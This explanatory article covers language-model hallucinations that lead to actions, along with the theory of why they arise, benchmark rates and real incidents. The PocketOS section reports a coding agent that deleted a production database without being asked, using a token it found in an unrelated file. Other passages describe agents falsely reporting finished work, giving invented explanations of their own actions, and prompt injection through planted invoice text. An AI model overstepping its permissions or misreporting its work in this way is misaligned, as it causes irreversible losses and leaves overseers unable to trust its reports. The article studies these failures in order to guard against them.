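# Language model hallucinations that are acted on: damage to money, people and machines, and the guardrails that limit it

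## What hallucinations are and why language models produce them

A hallucination is output that a language model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the source or situation it should reflect. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A hallucination may only mislead its reader, but it does damage when a person or machine acts on it, for example by paying an invoice, giving a patient a dose of medicine or moving a robot arm.

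Some systems act on a language model's output without a person checking it first. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using software tools or controlling a machine. It works through tool calls, which are structured requests that make other software do something, such as send a payment or delete a file. The model produces only text, and a surrounding program extracts the request from that text and runs it. If a tool call contains a false account number, the program can send money to the wrong account before anyone has read the request.

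### Kinds of hallucination

The simplest kind of hallucination is a false fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

A model can also contradict a document it has been given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news article about a company whose quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. In the model's summary, the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. The error is easy to miss because the revenue figure is correct.

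Models that take images as input may describe objects that are not in the scene. For example, the camera shows a plate and a cup, but the model also describes a knife. A robot that plans from this description will reach for something that isn't there.

Agents can also invent tools, or invent the arguments they pass to real ones. Suppose an agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. It may try to call a third tool, for cancelling shipments, that doesn't exist. This usually does little harm because the call fails. An invented argument is worse because the call can succeed. If the agent calls the refund tool with an order number that appears nowhere in the conversation, the number may well belong to another customer, and the software would normally accept it.

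Finally, an agent may report work that it never did. For example, it may write in its closing message that it made a backup and checked the copy, when the log contains no backup command. A person or a second program relying on that message may then delete the original.

### Where the definitions differ

Researchers disagree on how broadly to define "hallucination". According to Liu and colleagues, the term was first used in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to include any fluent statement that is factually wrong. Researchers working on agents now also use it for actions that do not fit the instructions, the task history or the observed state of the environment.

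The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one of these usages and not under another. Suppose a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct.

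Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by making three choices explicit: the reference world for judging claims, the part of that world available to the model, and the rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in the output then counts as true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Buyers can learn little from a vendor's promise of 40% fewer hallucinations until the vendor names the reference world.

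But their definition is too lenient on unknown claims for anyone who intends to act on them, because it does not automatically count unconfirmed claims as hallucinations. The older rule from summarisation is safer here, since a bank account number that no record supports is as unfit for a payment as a wrong one.

### Similar faults with other causes

Some wrong actions look like the result of hallucination but have a different cause. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction, such as a command in an invoice to pay a different account. The model may read the invoice correctly, but it fails to separate the material it should process from the instructions it should follow. A more truthful model would not necessarily be safer against this attack.

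If a database returns the wrong balance and a model repeats it, the error is an ordinary software fault. The model's statement is false but matches its source, so the database needs fixing. Outdated data is harder to classify. A model that repeats last year's price from an old price list has reported its source correctly. If it instead states that price from memory as today's, it has made a false claim about the present, which many people would call a hallucination. It is still useful to separate outdated claims from invented ones, because a fresh lookup corrects only the outdated ones.

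Liu and colleagues also exclude planning errors, in which an agent has correct information about the situation but still chooses badly. For example, it can have the right arrival time for a flight but book the taxi for half an hour earlier.

Deliberate deception is the hardest to tell apart from hallucination. The word implies that the model internally represents the truth but outputs something else to serve some goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's newest models, has a separate section on "blocker deception". A false report of finished work could be either a hallucination or a deception, and a reader can't tell which from the message alone. Someone who compares the report with the log will catch both.

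### Why training produces false statements

The most developed explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining creates the errors and that the way developers score models afterwards lets hallucinations persist. In pretraining, developers fit a model to a huge collection of text to produce a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

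The argument about pretraining starts by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of labelling statements as valid or not. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating is at least as hard as labelling, in the sense that a model that would label statements badly must also generate errors.

Suppose that every plausible statement belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors, and that the training text contains no errors. In a quiz on telling the two apart, half of the statements come from the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are drawn at random from E. Any base model can be used to classify them, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is labeled "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise.

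The quiz-taker can go wrong by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts 10% of all the errors, the model will generate those errors more than 10% of the time. If it rejects valid statements, real text contains statements to which the model gives low probability. A model that produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text must then produce some too, and most of them will be false because there are too few valid statements to account for many of them.

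Each half of the quiz contributes half of the overall mark, so adding the two kinds of mistake brings in a factor of two:

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

δ measures miscalibration, defined here as the gap between how often the model produces high-probability statements and how often those statements occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because pretraining improves the model's fit to the text, and scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the fit if there were a gap.

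A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the quiz-taker mislabels 10% of birthday statements and δ is close to zero, the base model gives a false birthday at least 19% of the time, even though the training text contains no errors.

### Facts that appear once

A model does worse on the quiz when the facts follow no pattern. Spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so no amount of data about other people helps with a person whose birthday the training text never mentions. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

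The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared yet, and the share of items that appear once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in a language model's training data, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It is more likely to be wrong about someone mentioned only in an obituary than about Einstein, whose birthday appears in many places.

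Under the exact theorem, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus 2/|E|, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ. Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, this lower bound is only about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound close to the singleton rate for a well-designed calibrated algorithm, so with enough data both bounds are close to the singleton rate.

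Much of the information an agent handles is arbitrary in this way. No pattern predicts an invoice number, a patient's allergies or the shelf on which a warehouse keeps a part, and the training text will rarely contain them even once. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect errors whenever an agent supplies a missing detail from memory. It is about base models and training data, so it doesn't give an error rate for an agent that reads these details from a record.

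Besides scarce facts, hallucinations can come from a model that is a poor fit for the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues also list as causes questions that no computer can answer in reasonable time, prompts unlike anything in the training text, and errors in that text, which models repeat.

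### Why guessing survives

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. A model that picks a birthday at random, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses when unsure will score higher than the one that abstains, and will rank higher on the leaderboard.

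"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can fix faults in real software. Nine give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair that contains hallucinations. The researchers propose changing the scoring of the main tests so that wrong answers lose points. They think this would do more to reduce hallucination than adding another specialised test for it.

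This part of the account describes incentives persuasively, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the mathematics. That evidence is a short proof and a survey of tests. An experiment that trained the same model under two scoring rules and compared the results would be stronger evidence.

### Objections and limits

One criticism of this line of theory concerns how it defines truth. The 2025 result extends earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on that earlier framework, points out that it oddly treats a "fact" as whatever the source of the training documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid and erroneous from the start, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors.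 That assumption is unrealistic, although Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to raise the model's error rate further.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of the theory. It does not account for the severity of errors, because it classes a reply only as right, wrong or "I don't know", so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong drug. Their definition also misses errors that depend on something outside the prompt, as when a user asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. These omissions are serious for someone connecting a model to a payment system, because an average error rate over all statements may have little to do with expected losses.

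Language models can now search for what they do not know, and several studies cited by Kalai and colleagues have found that this reduces hallucinations. But a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and the same scoring then still favours a guess. Search also does little to prevent miscounts, or summaries that contradict a document the model already has.

The most important practical objection is that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which means declining to answer or act when it is not sure enough. This works mathematically, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs. Kalai and colleagues describe a somewhat more useful example, a system that has a database of fixed questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude, contrary to much commentary, that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. But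 under their own inequality, a model that never errs must have a large δ, so it can no longer match the text it learned from, which a bank would gladly accept.

In open-ended work, nobody can list the safe questions in advance, so abstention catches only the claims the model is uncertain about and misses false claims it makes with high confidence. Each abstention also leaves a question unanswered or a task undone, so a model can reach a very low error rate by abstaining so often that it is of very little use. How well current models balance accuracy against usefulness has to be measured.

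### Current rates

The most useful public figures come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models. Its test of factual recall, AA-Omniscience, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues drew them from academic and industry sources (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the firm launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones. The current version has 3,000 questions in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. The firm runs the test without giving models search or other tools.

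The firm's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. To get wrong answers per 100 questions, one needs the accuracy as well:

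wrong answers per 100 = (100 − accuracy in %) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11% at high effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model spends on reasoning. Out of 100 questions, Carbon fails to answer 42 correctly. It gives wrong answers to 11% of those 42, or about 4.6 questions, and declines or only partly answers the other 37 or so.

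The table shows the same calculation for four models. Values marked ≈ are missing figures worked out using the firm's published net score, which is the number of correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers combined, excluding partial answers and refusals.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong share of answers given |
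|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | ≈ 2 | ≈ 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | ≈ 5 | ≈ 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈ 57% | ≈ 12 | ≈ 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈ 65% | 50% | ≈ 17 | ≈ 21% |

The last column matters most to somebody who will act on whatever answer arrives, and it does not follow the published hallucination rate. Fable has a higher rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more and so has fewer occasions to guess. Of the two Gemini models, Argon is more cautious. Out of every 100 questions, it gets ten fewer right than Carbon and about two and a half fewer wrong. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

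Late 2026 models range from about 4% to 59% on the published rate. Argon is at the low end, level with Carbon at its medium setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy is second only to Fable's 79%, so it fails to give the correct answer to at least 21 questions in 100. At a rate of 59%, it answers at least 12 of those wrongly.

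In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the older version of the test, at 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Together, these figures mean 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. Scores on that version are not directly comparable with the new ones. By September, the hallucination rate for OpenAI's best model had dropped from 92% to 51% in a single generation (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This steep fall and the wide gap between companies today suggest that much of the rate depends on developers' choices in post-training, which fits the view that the statistical floor applies only to base models.

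These numbers are not error rates for deployed systems, because the questions are deliberately hard and an agent that can look things up will often do better than a model working from memory. But the test covers only one kind of hallucination, false facts. A model with a rate of 4% may still misread a contract, invent an order number or report a backup that it never made.

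## Finding the false claims that can cause damage

An average error rate is a poor guide to losses, so anyone connecting a model to payments, records or machines should start by listing every action its output can trigger. For each action, they should also list the claims that must be true for it to be right.

A refund issued by an agent is correct only if the order exists and belongs to the customer asking, the goods qualify, and the shop has not already returned the money. The agent may make fifty other statements in the same conversation, about sizes or delivery times, and a mistake in one of those may annoy the customer but does not trigger a payment.

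### Action-critical claims

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives a test for which claims matter. The correct decision on any action a model proposes is to allow it, ask a person first, or block it. A claim is action-critical if switching it between true and false changes that decision while the user's instruction and the rules for the tool stay the same. An invented object in a picture caption is usually not action-critical, because no action depends on it. An invented payee in a payment instruction is, because the payment should go ahead only if the payee is right.

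The same claim can be critical for one action and irrelevant to another. An invoice's due date hardly matters if a program only files invoices, but if the program pays each invoice on its due date, a wrong date means paying early or late. The list of critical claims therefore has to start from the actions, because a general list of important facts would miss this difference.

Zhang and colleagues use the term hallucination-to-action conversion for cases where a system does something it should not have done because an unsupported claim stood in for a condition that the action requires. The model may have generated the claim or adopted it from another source. Unsupported claims include false claims, claims without any evidence, and claims whose only source is material that an outsider could have written. An attacker can exploit the last kind with a fake web page that passes for a supplier's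 official site. The page needs no commands, so a filter that looks for planted instructions will find nothing to remove.

The matching measure is the fraction of unsupported action-critical claims that end in an unsafe action. A model could hallucinate often and still score zero if something stopped every critical error in time.

The lists are short. For sending an email, Zhang and colleagues require a trusted recipient, text that matches what the user wanted and a permitted attachment. But a model should not write the lists alone. When asked for the conditions behind 12 other tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exactly reproduced only 46% of the 50 conditions that experts had written. Grouping conditions of similar meaning raised the figure to 88%. Testing with simulated attacks raised it to 96%, and an expert's review, which took less than a minute per tool, brought it to 100%. That figure is measured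 against the experts' own list, so there may still be conditions that the experts overlooked. The researchers also did not test database administration or robots, where a missing condition can cause serious damage.

The list of actions should cover everything the agent could do with any password or key it can reach, not just what it can do with the tools its developer meant it to use.

### Three routes to damage

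The most obvious way for a false claim to cause damage is direct execution. Software runs the tool call before anyone has read it, so only another program can check the claim in time.

A person may also act on the output. A nurse may give a dose listed in a summary, or a clerk may approve a payment because of a note from the model that the invoice matches the order. A system like this may look harmless because it has no tools, so the list of actions should include the decisions people make based on its text. The person is a safeguard only if they have access to the evidence and time to check it. A clerk who sees only the note can't tell whether the invoice matches the order.

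The third route, storage and reuse, is the hardest to spot. Suppose an agent falsely records in a customer's file that it has verified the customer's identity. A week later, a second agent reads the file and changes the customer's bank details. A check that compares the second agent's claim with the file will pass, because the agent reported the file correctly and nothing in the file shows that the original claim was unsupported. Labeling each stored note with its origin would help, because later programs could then distinguish a model's statement from the result of an identity check.

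*Gone in 9 seconds*, a news article from the Australian Computer Society, describes a February 2026 preprint in which researchers from several American universities gave agents access to files, email and online accounts. Among other failures, the researchers saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. This is only indirect evidence that false claims spread between agents, because an unsafe practice is not quite the same as a false claim.

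### What makes a false claim costly

The severity of the damage depends on how much one action can do, how fast it happens, whether anyone can reverse it and whether anyone would notice. Permissions mostly determine how much one action can do. If an agent can refund at most $50 at a time, a refund on an invented order number loses at most $50.

An agent can act so fast that nobody has a chance to step in before it does damage. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a person who took ten seconds to react would have lost more than 4,000 files.

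An action is reversible if people can fully undo its effects with a reasonable amount of time and money. Deleting a file is reversible if a good copy exists elsewhere, but may not be otherwise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season and months of work.

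People tend to underrate the last feature, whether anyone would notice. For an error that repeats, a rough estimate is:

total loss ≈ loss per action × actions per day × days until someone notices − amount recovered

Ranking errors by size alone can put a less damaging error above a more damaging one. Suppose a model misreads a contract and grants a discount that costs the seller $40 on each of 200 invoices a day. If nobody notices for 30 days, the seller loses $240,000. A single mistaken payment of $50,000 is far larger than any one of those discounts, but it costs very little if the payee returns the money the next morning.

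### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Some reports have the wrong date, including Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gives "Friday, April 25", although the 25th was a Saturday. The entry in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing has the 24th, which fits Crane's account.

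The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a test environment separate from the live production system, when a login credential didn't match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single delete command, and the deletion took nine seconds.

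That command would have been right only if several claims had been true, whether or not the agent ever put them into words.

| Claim behind the deletion | What was the case | What would have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the volume would fix the login problem | No public evidence supports this | Comparing the two credentials |
| The deletion would affect staging only | The volume held production data | Looking up which environments used the volume |
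| The deletion was part of the job | Nobody had requested it | Comparing the command with the instruction |
| The token was for this purpose | PocketOS had created it to manage web domains | Asking the token's owner |
| PocketOS could recover from a mistake | The command took effect at once and removed the volume's backups too | Reading Railway's page on backups, then testing a restore |

The claim about staging caused most of the damage. If it had been true, PocketOS would have lost some test data and perhaps an hour of work. It was also easy to check. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in a specific environment, and explains how to look up both. It warns that the delete command permanently removes the volume "and all its data". The page does not state outright that a deletion reaches every environment, but the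 distinction was reason enough to run a harmless lookup before deleting anything.

Using a key meant for something else and deleting data without a request are both in the table, but they are breaches of permission rather than hallucinations. A model with perfect knowledge of the volume could still have done both. Crane had also set explicit safety rules for the project, but they did not stop the command.

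Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits at all, so a key for managing domains could also delete a production volume. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens did exist, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where a key works, to one workspace, project or environment. The post mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps. A token limited to production might therefore still have been able to delete production data, which is essentially Crane's complaint.

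They also disagree about who gave the agent this power. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes a statement to ABC News in which Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. When critics told Crane that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access, ACS reports that he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The distinction hardly matters when listing the actions an agent can take, because the list should include everything permitted by any key in a file the agent can read.

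PocketOS's recent backups disappeared along with the data. Railway's *Backups* page includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Before the incident, a customer, tlonny, wrote in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* of often wiping test volumes and fearing that they would one day wipe production by accident and lose the backups too. A tired engineer could have made the same mistake as the AI agent at PocketOS. Railway's dashboard would have given the engineer 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API the agent used allowed no time to undo it.

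On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Once Cooper and Crane were in contact, Railway recovered the data in 30 minutes from separate disaster backups that it kept offsite. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

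### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging and had not verified this or read Railway's documentation. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane treats this reply as the agent's on-the-record account, and many news reports treated it in much the same way.

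The model's explanation of its actions could itself be a hallucination. A language model answers a question about its past behaviour by generating a plausible continuation of the conversation, and by then the conversation contained a disaster, a set of broken rules and an angry question. An apologetic list of failures was a very likely continuation, whatever had produced the command.

Some of the agent's reply can still be checked. A log would show whether the agent had opened the documentation, and the command itself proves that it sent the deletion. But the reply can't establish that a "guess" about staging led to the command. Anything the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, though still incomplete. The rest of the public account comes from Crane and Railway, and each had a reason to blame the other. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

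An agent's wording is also a poor guide to whether it had grounds for a claim. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to the model in the PocketOS case, 150 claims that agents had made and asked whether each had trusted support, untrusted support or none. Claude saw the claims and some context but not the evidence records. Its answers matched those records only a third of the time, partly because it tended to accept any claim that contained a phrase such as "trusted instruction".

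### Locating the error afterwards

If an agent's own explanation is unreliable, another model could read the full log and look for the step where things went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 693 logs from seven kinds of agent, 443 of them with a hallucination that led to a wrong result. Human annotators marked the responsible step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the final result right. In one log, the agent mixed up three regions in its first step, but the error became visible only in a later calculation, which led to a wrong answer.

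Of the 13 models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when given the whole log at once. It found the responsible step in 41.1% of the hallucinated cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 32.7%. Its score rose to 42.7% when it received the log one step at a time, but this used more than three times as much text. When given the whole log, GPT-5 did worse on longer logs, finding the step in 40.3% of those with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

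Results were worst for errors in using tools, such as a wrong argument or an unnecessary call. The five commercial models averaged 11.6% on these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at 19.4%, while GPT-5 scored 4.9%, below chance. Yet an agent's errors cause damage through its tool use. The PocketOS deletion, for example, was a tool call with the wrong target.

These figures probably understate what an investigator could achieve today. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers deliberately excluded the easy logs, on which four models had agreed. The task is also hard for people, since the human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time. Still, an operator should not count on working out the cause afterwards. Recording which claims each action depends on, and the evidence for each claim, before the action runs is safer. An investigator can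 then check the recorded claims to find the false one instead of inferring it from the agent's prose.

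## Losses of money and property

A false output costs money most directly when a model supplies the payee, amount or balance used to make a payment. An agent that pays invoices may get one digit of an account number wrong, or may read €1.250 on a German invoice, where the point separates thousands, as €1.25.

How long a payer has to correct a mistake depends largely on the payment method. Cardholders can usually dispute a charge for weeks or months. An instant bank transfer arrives within seconds, and after that the sender's bank can normally only ask for the money back. A transfer on a cryptocurrency network becomes final within seconds or minutes, and no bank can recall it.

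Small error rates add up because each payment depends on several claims. If a model gets each of k fields wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, then:

share of payments with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model misreads 0.5% of fields and each invoice has four that matter (the payee, the account number, the amount and the due date), about 2% of invoices will contain an error. A firm can't get its error rate from general tests of factual recall, so it has to measure the rate on its own documents, preferably field by field, since a wrong due date usually costs much less than a wrong account number.

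### Invented figures in trades, valuations and loans

An invented figure can do more damage inside a calculation than its size suggests. A common way to value a company that grows steadily is:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

A company with a cash flow of $1 million, a required return of 8% and growth of 3% is worth $20 million. If a language model uses a growth rate of 4% with no document to support it, the valuation rises by a quarter, to $25 million. A buyer who sees only the final figure cannot tell that the growth rate was invented.

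A valuation can be corrected until somebody signs a deal based on it, but there is far less time to correct a trade. A trade on an electronic exchange binds both sides as soon as it executes, often within a fraction of a second, even though US shares don't formally change hands until the next business day. Exchanges cancel mistaken trades only in narrow circumstances, such as when the price is far from the market price. A trader who bought shares by mistake can sell them at once, but must bear the trading costs and any fall in the price in the meantime.

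In lending, an invented income figure does no harm until the lender pays out or refuses the loan. A lender that pays out may not learn for years whether the borrower can repay. An applicant who is wrongly refused may lose a house to another buyer within days. US law entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons, so they may spot the wrong figure, but perhaps not before the house is sold.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

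On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger 52.4 million cryptocurrency tokens instead of a gift worth about $300. Its developer was Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash gave the agent $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana network, and told it to turn this into $1 million. The agent also had its own X account.

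Strangers soon created a token, LOBSTAR, named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. The agent repeatedly sent small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who begged from it on X, usually with an insult. On the Sunday, a user called Treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. At 4:32 pm UTC, the agent sent him all its LOBSTAR tokens.

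The first explanation to spread was a decimal error. HodlFM (2026) quotes an X user called Branch, who proposed that the agent had tried to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and sent a thousand times as many. Solana records token amounts as whole numbers of a smallest unit. LOBSTAR has six decimal places, so one token is a million units. A program that converted the amount using nine decimal places would send a thousand times too much. SOL has nine, so confusing the two tokens' decimal places would produce this error. Branch thought the nine came from USDC, a token tied to the dollar, but USDC has six on Solana.

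In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published as pashpashpash, Pash blames the loss on a crash. He writes that the agent's conversation included a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters, and that the model provider rejected every request containing that name, so the session could not continue. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, normally prompts it to save important facts to files before compressing a long conversation, but the session crashed before reaching that point.

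Pash had to start a new session. The agent still had the files that described its personality and tools, but no file recorded its token balance. Pash told it to read its old conversations. From these it learned to buy tokens for beggars, but not that it already held 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR for Treasure David, checked its balance afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

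Pash's explanation is better because it accounts for the empty wallet. A decimal error would have emptied it only if a thousand times the intended gift matched the agent's entire holding by chance. A larger transfer would have failed for lack of funds, and a smaller one would have left some tokens behind. Branch also seems to have calculated the 52,439 figure by dividing the amount actually sent by a thousand, so the matching digits are not evidence of a decimal error. The only real support for that theory is that 52,439 tokens happened to be worth roughly 4 SOL.

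Pash is an interested party, and the statement that the agent "assumed" the balance was its purchase is an inference about a model's behaviour. Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt, but HodlFM found no public confirmation.

On Pash's account, this was a hallucination in the sense used here. The balance lookup returned the right number, and the model then made a false claim about where the tokens had come from. A subtraction would have exposed it:

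tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

So would a rough check of size, because $300 bought only tens of thousands of tokens at that day's prices.

### What the transfer cost

Headline figures for the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000, but they measure different things. The lower figure comes from the agent's post on X about "a quarter million dollars", and DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* gives the same value "on paper".

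| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $300 | The intended gift |
| $250,000 | Paper value in the agent's post |
| $441,788 | Paper value at the time of the transfer, according to HodlFM |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient got by selling everything within about 15 minutes |
| Almost $550,000 | Paper value after the price had risen, according to SolanaFloor |

Paper value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, which assumes that somebody will buy all of them at that price. LOBSTAR had few buyers, so each sale pushed the price down, and the recipient received on average less than a tenth of a cent per token. The total was about 9% of the $441,788 paper value.

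Pash couldn't have sold the whole holding quickly for $441,788 either, so the $40,000 is a better estimate of the cash lost, although a patient seller might have got more. The joke attracted traders, their trading generated fees for the agent, and by the end of the weekend its wallet had reportedly recovered to more than $300,000.

If a company paid its suppliers in dollars and its agent sent $300,000 instead of $300, the recipient could spend the full $300,000.

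### Unwanted purchases

For most consumers, the losses will be much smaller. In November 2026, the investor Matt Smith posted a conversation with an AI agent that had ordered him 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list, according to *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026). When Smith replied that the list had no line for eggs, the agent wrote that it had added them for no reason.

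The order was based on the false claim that Smith wanted eggs. Comparing the cart with the list would have caught the error. The agent's first explanation was a second hallucination about the same list. The agent also wrote of "the cart you checked out", which suggests that Smith approved the order himself without noticing the eggs. If so, a person acted on a model's output, and the approval step did not prevent the mistaken purchase.

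A shopper can often cancel an online order before it ships, and can return many goods after that. EU law gives online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases, but it exempts food that spoils quickly. Flights and concert tickets often cause larger losses than such food, because they cost more and many are non-refundable from the moment of booking. Sellers can lose money too, for instance when a shop's chatbot describes a refund policy that doesn't exist and a customer relies on it.

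### A $50,000 loop without a clear hallucination

Agents can also waste a lot of money without making any obvious false claim. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that an unnamed global financial-services provider used to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null, the marker a database uses for an empty field, and the tool that should have formatted the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour.

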